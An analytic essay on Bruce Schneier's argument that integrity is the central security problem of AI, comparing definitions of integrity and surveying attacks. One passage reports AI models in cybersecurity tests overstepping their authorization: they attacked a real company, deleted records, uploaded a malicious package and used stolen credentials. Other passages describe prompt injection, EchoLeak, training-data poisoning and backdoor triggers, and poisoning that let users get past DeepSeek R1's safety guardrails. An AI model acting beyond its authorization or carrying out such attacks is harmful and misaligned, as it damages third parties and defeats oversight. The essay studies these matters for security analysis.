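# Bruce Schneier's argument that integrity is the central security problem of AI

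## Schneier's claim and the three properties of computer security

Computer security aims to give systems three properties, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if only authorized people can see it. It has integrity, in the narrow sense, if nobody has altered it without authorization. It is available if people can use it when they need it. In essays and talks from 2025 and 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI makes integrity the most important of the three. In his view, an AI system, however capable, doesn't deserve trust if someone may have corrupted its data, training or computation.

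Schneier has written a newsletter on security since 1998 and a blog since 2004. He had published 14 books by January 2026, when he gave a lecture at the University of Waterloo titled *Integrity in a World of AI*. He teaches at Harvard and the University of Toronto, and is chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company that works on Solid, a standard for personal data storage. He therefore has a professional stake in Solid, which he recommends as part of the solution to the integrity problem.

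A hospital record illustrates the triad. Suppose a patient's file notes a penicillin allergy. If a stranger reads the file, confidentiality has failed. If someone deletes the note, integrity has failed, and a doctor may prescribe the drug. If the network goes down and the doctor cannot open the file, availability has failed. US law on health records uses the same three terms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines integrity as meaning that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authorization. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), Schneier also uses the deleted allergy note, as an example of a way to commit murder. He defines "integrity" more broadly than the law does, to cover honest mistakes as well as tampering.

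The three failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A doctor who sees a blank screen knows that something is wrong and can ask the patient, but gets no such warning when a file has been altered.

### From connected devices to AI

Schneier worried about false information long before he worried about AI. In *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (2000) he described a forged e-mail that led a press-release service to announce the resignation of the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company. The share price fell 61 percent, from $113 to $43, before the hoax came to light. Schneier predicted that such "semantic attacks", which exploit the meaning people find in content, would become more serious than attacks on hardware or software. He thought they would be even worse against computers, because a computer cannot look for corroboration as a person would. The investors who lost most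 in the Emulex hoax were those with preprogrammed orders to sell. Schneier did not call this an integrity problem. In 2000 he used "integrity" to mean a cryptographic tool, which was not enough to protect against false information.

Integrity became central to Schneier's argument in 2016, when he was writing about the spread of computers into cars, locks and medical devices. In *Integrity and Availability Threats*, published that January, he used driverless cars as his example. An eavesdropper on their communications can learn where the cars are going, someone who feeds them false information can make them crash, and someone who disables the whole system can leave every car unable to start. In July he generalized the point in *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things*, writing that on connected devices, threats to integrity and availability are "much worse than confidentiality threats".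 He quoted two forecasts by the US Director of National Intelligence. In 2015 the director thought that attackers "might" turn from stealing or blocking data to manipulating it. A year later the director thought it almost certain that they would emphasize manipulation more, and expected the adoption of AI in utilities and healthcare to make the effects worse.

Schneier gave integrity and availability equal first place in 2016, but by 2025 he put integrity first by itself. In March 2025 he and Davi Ottenheimer, his co-author on several of these pieces, published *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*. They wrote that all three properties matter to different degrees in different contexts, but that integrity "will be paramount" in a world of AI agents, meaning models that use tools repeatedly to carry out a task, with effects outside the conversation. On April 29 Schneier gave a talk at the RSA Conference,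 a large security industry meeting in San Francisco, which was published in June as *AI and Trust* (2025). He predicted that integrity would be the key security problem of the next decade and put attacks on availability last of the three. He made the claim most bluntly in *The Age of Integrity*, in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, where he told anyone building an AI system that "integrity is your biggest security problem".

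Schneier's stated reason in the April talk for emphasizing integrity over availability is that the profession is used to the confidentiality and availability problems, while the integrity problem is new. That reason is weak by itself, since a familiar problem can still be a large one. In 2016 he imagined a city whose emergency telephone line goes down for a day, and such an outage would still be harmful in a world with AI. The March essay offers a better reason almost in passing, when Schneier and Ottenheimer warn that an AI system working from corrupted data can produce subtly flawed output that looks valid. People may act on such output for months, whereas they notice an outage within minutes.

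Schneier repeated the claim in his 2026 talks with small changes of emphasis. In the abstract of his January 27 lecture at Waterloo, he called integrity the most important and most elusive of the three properties. In the abstract for a University of Toronto talk he had announced for February 4, part of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, he complained that security professionals have long ignored integrity. On March 25 he returned to the San Francisco conference, now called RSAC, to argue for systems that are "integrous," an obsolete adjective for "having integrity" that he wants to revive. He spoke on integrous AI again in the autumn, at a conference he described in *AI Security* (2026).

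*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), which Schneier adapted from an August keynote at the hacker conference DEF CON, is hard to reconcile with his other texts. In it he distinguished people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AI systems hacking on their own without malice. He wrote that the first, which is the threat behind most of his integrity argument, matters less than the other two. These positions are consistent if integrity is the main problem for those who build AI and AI-driven hacking is the main problem for society at large. But his 2025 prediction about the key security problem of the decade had no such restriction, and it conflicts with the DEF CON ranking unless "integrity" covers much more than attacks.

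### Why accuracy does not earn trust

The ranking rests on an argument about trust, most of which Schneier had already presented in a 2023 essay also called *AI and Trust*. Interpersonal trust, the kind people have in a friend, is based on the friend's character more than on any particular action. Social trust is the ability to rely on strangers, and it is based on reliability and predictability. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust and allow it to grow to the size of a whole society. Either a friend or the post office can carry a parcel across town, but only the post office's kind of reliability can support a worldwide delivery network.

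Schneier argues in the 2025 talk that people regularly confuse the two and treat companies as friends when they are services. He calls online services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user while secretly working for their owners. He expects AI to make this confusion worse. People will talk to AI systems in ordinary language and so think of them as human, and they will often have no alternative to using them. An assistant that knows its user's moods and habits will also be more intimate than any search engine. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether it is the best deal or the hotel paid the AI company for the recommendation.

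A chatbot that steers users toward hotels that pay is doing what its owner built it to do. Nobody has tampered with it, so this part of the argument does not yet concern integrity in the narrow sense. Schneier separates failures caused by the companies that control AI from failures caused by outsiders who hack it. He would address the companies mainly through regulation, and integrity becomes an issue when outsiders interfere.

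Schneier argues that accuracy cannot establish an AI system's integrity. Suppose an AI adviser in a trade negotiation has given sound advice in 99 out of 100 tests. Those tests measure how the system performs when nobody interferes, so they don't show what it will do when a foreign government has a reason to change an answer and has found a way to do so. An attacker who can choose the moment needs to change only one answer. A more capable system has the same problem, and if anything, its users check it less.

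Schneier says that an AI system without a guarantee against hacking "just won't be trusted", but a few paragraphs later he says that people will use and trust these systems even though they are not trustworthy. The first statement makes sense only as a claim about what people ought to do. By March 2026 he had clarified the wording, telling his audience that a system without such a guarantee "can't be trusted", according to SC World's *RSAC 2026*. A guarantee is still a very high standard. Nobody can guarantee that a bank's computers are free of intruders, but people reasonably keep money in banks because audits catch many errors and the law provides compensation for many losses. Schneier's argument would be more defensible if he asked only for the same kind of assurance about AI, with ways to detect tampering and recover from it.

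### The argument in four premises

Schneier makes his case in pieces, mostly across the three texts of 2025. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People will use AI in settings where someone gains by changing its output.
2. Most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks.
3. Manipulated output does more harm than eavesdropping or disruption, above all when AI agents act on it.
4. Today's systems cannot reliably tell data from commands, and engineers lack ways to measure integrity or to restore it after a failure.

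Conclusion: integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone who builds an AI system.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for the cases Schneier names, such as a political strategist or a legal researcher, where an opponent would clearly want to influence the advice. Schneier makes the stronger claim that "almost all" AI systems will operate in an adversarial environment, but it is not obvious that anyone would want to corrupt a program that sorts holiday photographs. The argument still holds without "almost all", because the systems that matter most are also the ones worth attacking.

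Premise 2 is a claim about frequency, which Schneier supports with examples, including doctored road signs and manipulated training data. Whether it holds depends heavily on how one classifies attacks. Even if it does hold, it would not establish that integrity is the central security problem, because rarer kinds of attack may do more harm.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, for which Schneier offers the least evidence. In *AI and Trust*, he says that an adversary will first want to manipulate an AI's output, failing that to eavesdrop on it, and failing that to disrupt it. This seems doubtful as a general account of what attackers want. A spy who can read a negotiator's exchanges with an AI adviser may prefer to keep reading them quietly, because manipulation risks discovery. An extortionist may want only to shut the system down until the victim pays. Attackers' preferences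 are also distinct from the harm they do, so inferring one from the other requires a separate argument.

The premise is much stronger for agents. A person who reads an AI's answer before deciding may catch a bad one, but when an agent moves money or adjusts a power grid, the corrupted output is already the action. SC World quotes Schneier's examples of the wrong braking distance and the wrong grid response, and his summary that correctness is paramount once computers have "write access to the world". This extends the 2016 argument about cars and door locks to software that makes its own decisions. But in that argument, a car that will not start was also a serious harm. A hospital or power company that comes to depend on agents will suffer when they stop, so the case for ranking integrity above availability is weaker than the case for ranking it above confidentiality.

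Premise 4 concerns the difficulty of protecting integrity. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier lists questions he thinks research has yet to answer, including how to test and measure integrity, how to build sensors whose readings others can verify, and how to recover from a breach. If he is right, builders have fewer tools against integrity failures than against leaks, so they should worry about integrity even if its failures were no more harmful.

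### Three eras of the web, and an older complaint

Schneier also links each property to a period in the web's history. In the version he wrote with Ottenheimer, availability mattered most in Web 1.0, in the 1990s and early 2000s, when organizations rushed to put their content online and favored quantity over quality. Confidentiality became the main concern in Web 2.0, as social media, shopping and online banking filled the web with personal data. They expect integrity to be essential to Web 3.0, their name for a coming web of decentralized services, connected machines and AI agents. The dates vary slightly between versions. In the Toronto abstract, the age of integrity has already begun, but at RSAC a few weeks later, Schneier said his audience was still in Web 2.0.

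This is a plausible description of what website owners cared about, but as a history of computer security it starts too late and in the wrong place. Cherdantseva and Hilton (2012), in *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to today*, trace the field back to two reports, from 1970 and 1972, on protecting classified information in military and government computers. Both reports concentrated on confidentiality, which was therefore the field's first concern, two decades before the web.

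In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that research had focused on the military's need for confidentiality and neglected the integrity that businesses needed. Unauthorized changes are a greater danger than disclosure for a company that has to control its assets and keep honest accounts. Clark and Wilson thought the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems, was inadequate on integrity for business use.

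Clark and Wilson also proposed a remedy, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) set out its rules in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Users work with trusted data only through approved programs, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. A bookkeeping program, for example, must post both halves of a double entry or neither. Each user may run only certain programs on certain data. Input from outside counts as untrusted until a program has validated it, and every operation goes into a log that nobody can alter. Duties are also divided so that no one can commit fraud alone. In purchasing, one employee requests the goods, another issues the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorizes payment.

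Thirty-eight specialists met in October 1987 to examine the model. They judged it a useful first approximation, but incomplete and not fully consistent. One of their hardest questions was whether a group of sound transactions is also sound as a whole. Many thought the most difficult step was assembling a trustworthy whole from trustworthy parts.

The episode supports Schneier's complaint that security professionals neglected integrity, since Clark and Wilson made nearly the same complaint 38 years earlier. But "ignored" is too strong, because the workshop was an attempt to correct the neglect, and its participants could draw on a formal integrity policy from 1977. The episode also weakens the idea that integrity has only now become important. Banks needed it before the web existed, and Schneier seems aware of this, since SC World reports that he named double-entry bookkeeping among the integrous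 systems people already have. If AI makes integrity more pressing than it was, the reason has to lie in what AI systems do and how they fail, and the four premises have to show this without relying on the sequence of eras.

Clark and Wilson's rules also require trusted data to agree with the real world. A warehouse database that nobody has tampered with still fails this requirement if it lists stock and the shelves are empty.

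## What Schneier means by integrity

Schneier gives two senses of integrity in *The Age of Integrity*. In the narrow sense, data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. The broad sense, which he prefers, requires data and computation to be correct from collection to deletion, whether an attacker or an accident threatens them. If a warehouse database lists stock on empty shelves but nobody has tampered with it, it has integrity only in the narrow sense.

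Schneier offers two everyday examples of integrity measures: the undo button, which reverses a mistake, and the reboot, which returns a computer to a known good state. Elsewhere he adds the checksum, a short number computed from a file. If anyone computes it again later and gets a different result, the file has changed. All three work against honest mistakes, which supports his decision to count accidents as integrity failures. But they only deal with changes, so if a nurse records the wrong allergy, the checksum will still match. Copy editing and peer review, which he also named in March 2026 according to SC World, come closer to the broad sense of integrity because they can catch statements that were wrong from the start.

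Schneier applies the broad sense of integrity to several kinds of problem. In a July 2025 essay on Solid, he and Ottenheimer complain of data brokers whose files could describe the same person as both a teenager and the parent of three teenagers. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), Schneier discusses a language model that changed "break" to "continue" while moving code between files, which produced an infinite loop that crashed the system. He calls this a failure of processing integrity, even though there was no attack. By October 2025 he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan were asking for "semantic integrity", which means verifying how a system interprets data as well as the data itself.

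Schneier uses an analogy to defend counting accidents as integrity breaches. If a website leaves personal data exposed, that is a privacy breach even if nobody looks. Likewise, he argues, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has an integrity breach even if nobody tampers with it. The analogy partly supports his argument, since it shows that a failure of protection can count as a breach without an attacker. But the exact counterpart of the exposed website is a database that anyone on the internet could edit but nobody has. That database is unprotected against unauthorized change, which is already a concern under the narrow sense of integrity. Schneier's conclusion is about accuracy, which the website example doesn't address.

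A guarantee is also harder to meet for accuracy than for privacy. A website can restrict a file to the people entitled to read it, but every large database contains mistakes, so every hospital always fails the standard as Schneier words it. A better argument for treating accidental and deliberate changes together starts from the patient. Someone with a penicillin allergy is in the same danger whether a murderer or a tired clerk deleted the note, and the hospital needs the same backups and logs to restore it. The argument is weaker for records that were wrong from the start, because a backup of a wrong record is wrong too.

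### Four kinds of integrity

Schneier and Ottenheimer divide integrity into four kinds in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, and attach a list of ten failures:

- Input integrity is the quality and authenticity of the data that enters a system. On the Boeing 737 MAX, faulty sensor data made an automated flight-control system push the nose down repeatedly, which led to a fatal crash in 2018.
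- Processing integrity means that a system turns inputs into outputs correctly. NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds.
- Storage integrity is the correctness of information while a system stores or communicates it. In 2020, Russian hackers compromised the process by which the company SolarWinds packaged its software, and 18,000 customers received malicious code.
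- Contextual integrity is the appropriate flow of information, according to the norms of its setting. The case on the list is Midjourney, an image generator that in 2023 often showed white men as CEOs whatever the user had asked for.

Six of the ten failures on the list involved no attacker, so the authors are clearly using the broad sense. The Midjourney case doesn't fit their definition, because a biased picture is not information flowing to the wrong place. A better example, from the body of the essay, is a smart speaker that listens to family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles.

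### Whether contextual integrity belongs here

The smart speaker is an odd example of an integrity failure because it may record every word accurately. The term "contextual integrity" comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), the theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, given people's social roles, the purpose and the governing norms. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking but may not tell the patient's employer. In this theory, integrity means keeping to the norms of a social setting, so people can violate it by sharing information that is true.

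Schneier nevertheless counts contextual integrity as part of AI integrity. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), a blog post from August, he cited two papers on the subject. One was *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, who tested how well language models keep what they remember about a user out of the wrong conversations. They invented ten users with an average of 147 personal facts each, then gave a model all the facts about one user and a task such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 had labeled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. They ran each task five times and counted a violation if the model revealed a fact even once in any task for which it was inappropriate.

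On that measure, GPT-4o violated the norms for 15 percent of the facts, GPT-5 for 25 percent and Qwen-3 32B for 69 percent. GPT-4o did best partly because it shared little information, including only 44 percent of the facts its tasks required. By definition, the measure also rises with the number of attempts. If a model leaks a fact 5 percent of the time, the probability that it leaks the fact at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

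These results concern models from 2025 and earlier, but newer ones still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 workplace tasks worded to elicit oversharing. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked something in 32.5 percent of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework did so in 94.4 percent. The two studies count different things, so their percentages do not show a trend. The labels in *CIMemories* are also open to dispute. When GPT-5.5 recreated them for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), it judged that an employee needed to mention at a performance review that they had become sober.

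A model that tells an employer a true fact about someone's health has failed at confidentiality. If every inappropriate flow of information were an integrity failure, the theft of credit card numbers would be one too, and confidentiality would become a branch of integrity. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by listing "contextual security" as a fourth goal alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. One finding in *CIMemories* does concern integrity in the broad sense. GPT-5 leaked different facts when given the same prompt again, and such erratic behavior is arguably a processing failure, whatever the subject. The rest of contextual integrity is better left out of the question of whether integrity outranks confidentiality, because including it would count privacy failures as evidence for integrity.

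### Narrower definitions

Other writers on AI security define integrity violations as requiring an attacker, or at least someone at fault. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. For predictive AI, the taxonomy defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that makes the system fail at its intended objectives and produce the outputs an adversary wants. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

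NIST's definition is stricter than Schneier's broad sense but doesn't quite match the narrow sense. A sticker on a road sign alters no data inside a car's computer, and the camera accurately records the altered sign. NIST still counts this as an integrity violation because someone is steering the system's output. Its definition depends on whether an adversary interfered, and altering data without authorization is only one way to interfere.

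Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, stay closer to the narrow sense. They define an AI system as having integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behavior. They worry mainly about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or changes training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Because their definition includes secret modifications, a model also loses its integrity if the head of an AI company quietly trains it to serve his or her own interests, even if that person has the authority to change it.

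Agents have prompted further proposals. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues keep the triad and add several properties. One is "goal integrity", which means that an agent pursues its authorized objective, within its constraints, "without adversarial redirection". They use a separate term, action and authorization integrity, for whether an agent's actions stay within the authority people have given it. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) defines a similar phrase, "belief and goal integrity", far more loosely, to mean that an agent's beliefs stay tied to reality and its objectives stay aligned with what the user intends. On that definition an agent can lose goal integrity without any adversary, so the disagreement over "integrity" extends to the new term.

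### Five hard cases

Suppose an AI legal researcher downloads a court opinion that misstates the law, and the file arrives exactly as the website holds it. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, raised this kind of case in response to *The Age of Integrity*. He wrote that garbage has integrity if it does not change in transit, and that the real problem with AI input is whether it is true. He is right about integrity in the narrow sense. In the broad sense, the opinion is an input failure, but then whoever secures the system becomes responsible for the truth of everything it reads. Under NIST's definition, the opinion is an integrity violation if a rival planted it to mislead the AI, but not if a clerk made a typing error.

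In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with a logic error that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and shutting down hospitals. Schneier and Ottenheimer call this a processing integrity failure, although it involved no falsehood. CrowdStrike had authorized the update, so integrity in the narrow sense was intact, and the victims lost availability. According to SC World, Schneier conceded that there was "no malicious actor" but argued that integrity failures which cause widespread harm are security failures. That test seems wrong, because a badly designed bridge can also cause widespread harm when it falls, without its collapse being a security failure.

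More importantly, Schneier and Ottenheimer classify the outage by its cause and ignore its effect. They do the same with Facebook's 2021 outage (a mistaken command), the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada (a control-room process that did not refresh) and the halt to US flights in 2023 (a corrupted database file). If outages that begin with an error count as integrity failures, few are left to count as availability failures, which makes integrity look like the bigger problem.

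The essay also classifies a confidentiality breach, the 2023 ChatGPT leak, as a failure of storage integrity. A bug had mixed up conversation histories, so some users saw other people's chats. The essay's reason is that users had no way to prove that the chats weren't theirs. The system had attached records to the wrong accounts, which is an error in the broad sense, but the obvious harm was that strangers could read private conversations.

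The chatbot that steers users toward hotels that pay its maker has integrity in the narrow sense. Whether it has integrity in the broad sense, which requires correct output, depends on whose standard defines "correct", because the recommendation is what the owner wanted but not what the user needed. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) resolves such conflicts in the owner's favor. It defines a property called "intent preservation" that puts an organization's policies first and checks the user's request against them. Banerjee and Aarne's definition would flag the chatbot only if someone had built in the favoritism secretly. Schneier would want to call the chatbot untrustworthy either way, but he needs his separate argument about double agents to do so, because his definition of integrity doesn't specify whose purposes count.

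The hardest case is a set of four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records there. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

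For the company that lost records, this was an integrity failure even in the narrow sense. It is less clear whether the models lacked integrity. Nobody had tampered with them or hijacked their task, so they had integrity in the narrow sense and goal integrity as Baek and colleagues define it. In the broad sense, there was at least an input failure, because the instructions were false. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), fits that reading because it described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

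Anthropic then tested whether false input was the whole explanation. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked authorization. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. So both input and processing failed, and "action and authorization integrity" describes the failure better than either of Schneier's senses.

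### A dilemma and a reply

The broad sense makes Schneier's thesis nearly true by definition. If integrity means that data and computation are correct, almost anything that goes wrong with a computer is an integrity failure, including many leaks and outages. Calling integrity the biggest security problem then means little more than that the biggest problem with AI systems is that they may go wrong, and it is hard to imagine evidence against that. With a definition like NIST's, one could test the thesis, and perhaps find it false, by counting attacks and comparing the damage they do. But that definition leaves out CrowdStrike, the Mars orbiter and the changed word in the code, all of which Schneier or his co-author wants to include.

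English has no common adjective for "integrity" as it has "available" for "availability". Schneier's campaign for "integrous", a word for which the Oxford English Dictionary quotes a sentence from 1657, runs into the same problem. Gary Stoneburner, another commenter on Schneier on Security, suggested "correct". If that word is adequate, the broad sense of integrity just means correctness.

Schneier's idea of integrity is best understood as a matter of checking. The definition he and Ottenheimer give in the *Spectrum* essay requires that "all transformations are verifiable" throughout the life of the data. On this reading, a system has integrity if people can check whether its data and computation are right, notice when they aren't, and restore a good state. A bank that catches a mistake at the end of the day and reverses it has integrity, but a model whose errors nobody could detect lacks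 it, even if its answers happen to be accurate. This explains why checksums, undo buttons and double-entry bookkeeping all count as integrity measures, and why integrity covers both accidents and attacks. Attacks require stronger tools because someone who can replace a file can often replace its checksum too, so the defender needs a digital signature that the attacker cannot forge.

Read this way, the thesis claims that builders of AI lack ways to check and repair their systems, and that this lack will do more harm than weak secrecy or unreliable service. That claim could be false, so the thesis is no longer empty. Schneier would have to give up some of his examples, since the ChatGPT leak would count mainly as a confidentiality failure, and compare outages with other harms instead of counting them as integrity failures. He would also have to keep the two senses of integrity apart. His premise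 that most attacks on AI are integrity attacks requires a definition that involves an attacker, such as NIST's. His premise that engineers cannot measure or restore integrity is about checking, and it would matter even if nobody ever attacked, so evidence for one premise is not automatically evidence for the other.

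## Whether attacks on AI are mainly attacks on integrity

Schneier offers no count to support his premise that "most modern attacks against AI systems are integrity attacks". In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they list nine types of attack under privacy (their term for confidentiality), six under integrity and three under availability. For predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, they list seven under integrity and four under each of the other two. These counts don't show how often attackers use each type, but they don't support Schneier's claim of "most" for chatbots and agents, the systems he worries about.

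The taxonomy lists some techniques under several goals. One is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page or e-mail, and a model that reads the text follows it as if it were an instruction. This technique appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the text can set the model a task so slow that the service becomes unusable, make it summarize a source falsely, or have it forward the user's e-mails to the attacker.

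Vassilev and colleagues also add a fourth attacker goal for generative AI, "misuse enablement", in which people get around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing malware has not stolen anything from the system or shut it down. This could be called an integrity violation, because the model no longer does what its maker intended, but the attacker is usually the user and the victims are other people.

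### Means and goals

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes an attack called EchoLeak, in which the attacker hides a malicious document in a company e-mail. The company's AI assistant retrieves the document and sends sensitive data to the attacker's server, without the user doing anything. EchoLeak is a confidentiality breach if attacks are classified by their goal, but an integrity violation if they are classified by their means, because the attacker gets the data by planting material that changes what the assistant does. The survey finds that planted instructions can also make an agent corrupt data or use up resources until the service fails.

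Schneier's claim is plausible only if it is about how attacks are carried out rather than what they achieve. Most attacks specific to AI work by changing what a model reads or learns. Exceptions include membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's ordinary answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

But classifying attacks by their method cannot show that AI has moved the main security problem from confidentiality to integrity, which is what Schneier needs to show. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Thieves have used SQL injection to steal many customer records. Classified by method, those thefts were also integrity attacks, yet people sensibly remember them as privacy disasters.

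### Road signs

Schneier's standard example of an integrity attack is a sticker on a road sign. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier built for research identified it as a speed limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car. In a 2025 study, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall the attacks did much worse than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it, so causing a brief error isn't enough.

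Schneier groups stickers with prompt injection because, he says, the model in both cases cannot tell legitimate data from malicious commands. That is wrong about the stickers, which contain no command and make the classifier misread a shape. His explanation does fit a newer attack by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who showed that signs with written instructions can misdirect drones and a small robotic vehicle controlled by a model that reads both images and text. These attacks fit premise 3 well because the attacker changes how a machine physically moves.

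### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish.

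The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to give models of every size tested a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The models wrote normally until they encountered the trigger, then produced gibberish. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion training tokens suited to the smallest model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion suited to the largest.

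Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, so the best-known poisoning experiment is an attack on availability if classified by its goal. They also fine-tuned a finished model, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the goal was misuse. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

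Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poison, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical prose that stated a false rule, for example that a file path containing "anthropic" calls for downloading and running a certain script. The attacker controls the script and can rewrite it at any time.

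After all the clean training, the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt that contained such a path. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts, and the smallest on 13.1 percent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it, and capability tests did not reveal a problem. The poisoned data totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the earlier experiment, but the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with about 500,000.

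Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. This attack also violated integrity and made misuse possible.

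Poisoned data can also look harmless. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal, although the lists contain only numbers.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent when it had none.

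Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report a result that is more troubling for anyone who wants to inspect data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other names or for no name, the student gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

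Their explanation is that the clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so training gives the model little reason to connect German with the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so only the name can account for the difference. The effect does not seem to depend on LoRA, which Clarke and colleagues also used on their language models, because they found it in a small image classifier when they trained all of it. There, adding correctly labeled digits raised the rate at which a trigger caused errors from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

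A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. Checksums and digital signatures would not help either, because every file is exactly as its creator left it. This supports Schneier's premise about how hard integrity is to check more than his premise about how common the attacks are.

### Russian propaganda and chatbots

In his April 2025 talk, Schneier said that Russian attacks "deliberately manipulate AI training data". He named no operation, but he probably meant the Pravda network, which was in the news at the time. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described the network's roughly 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual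 language model. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

News coverage conflated two ways that disinformation can reach a chatbot. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard statement that refers to "retrieved data". A model learns from training data before release, while retrieved data comes from web pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a user's question.

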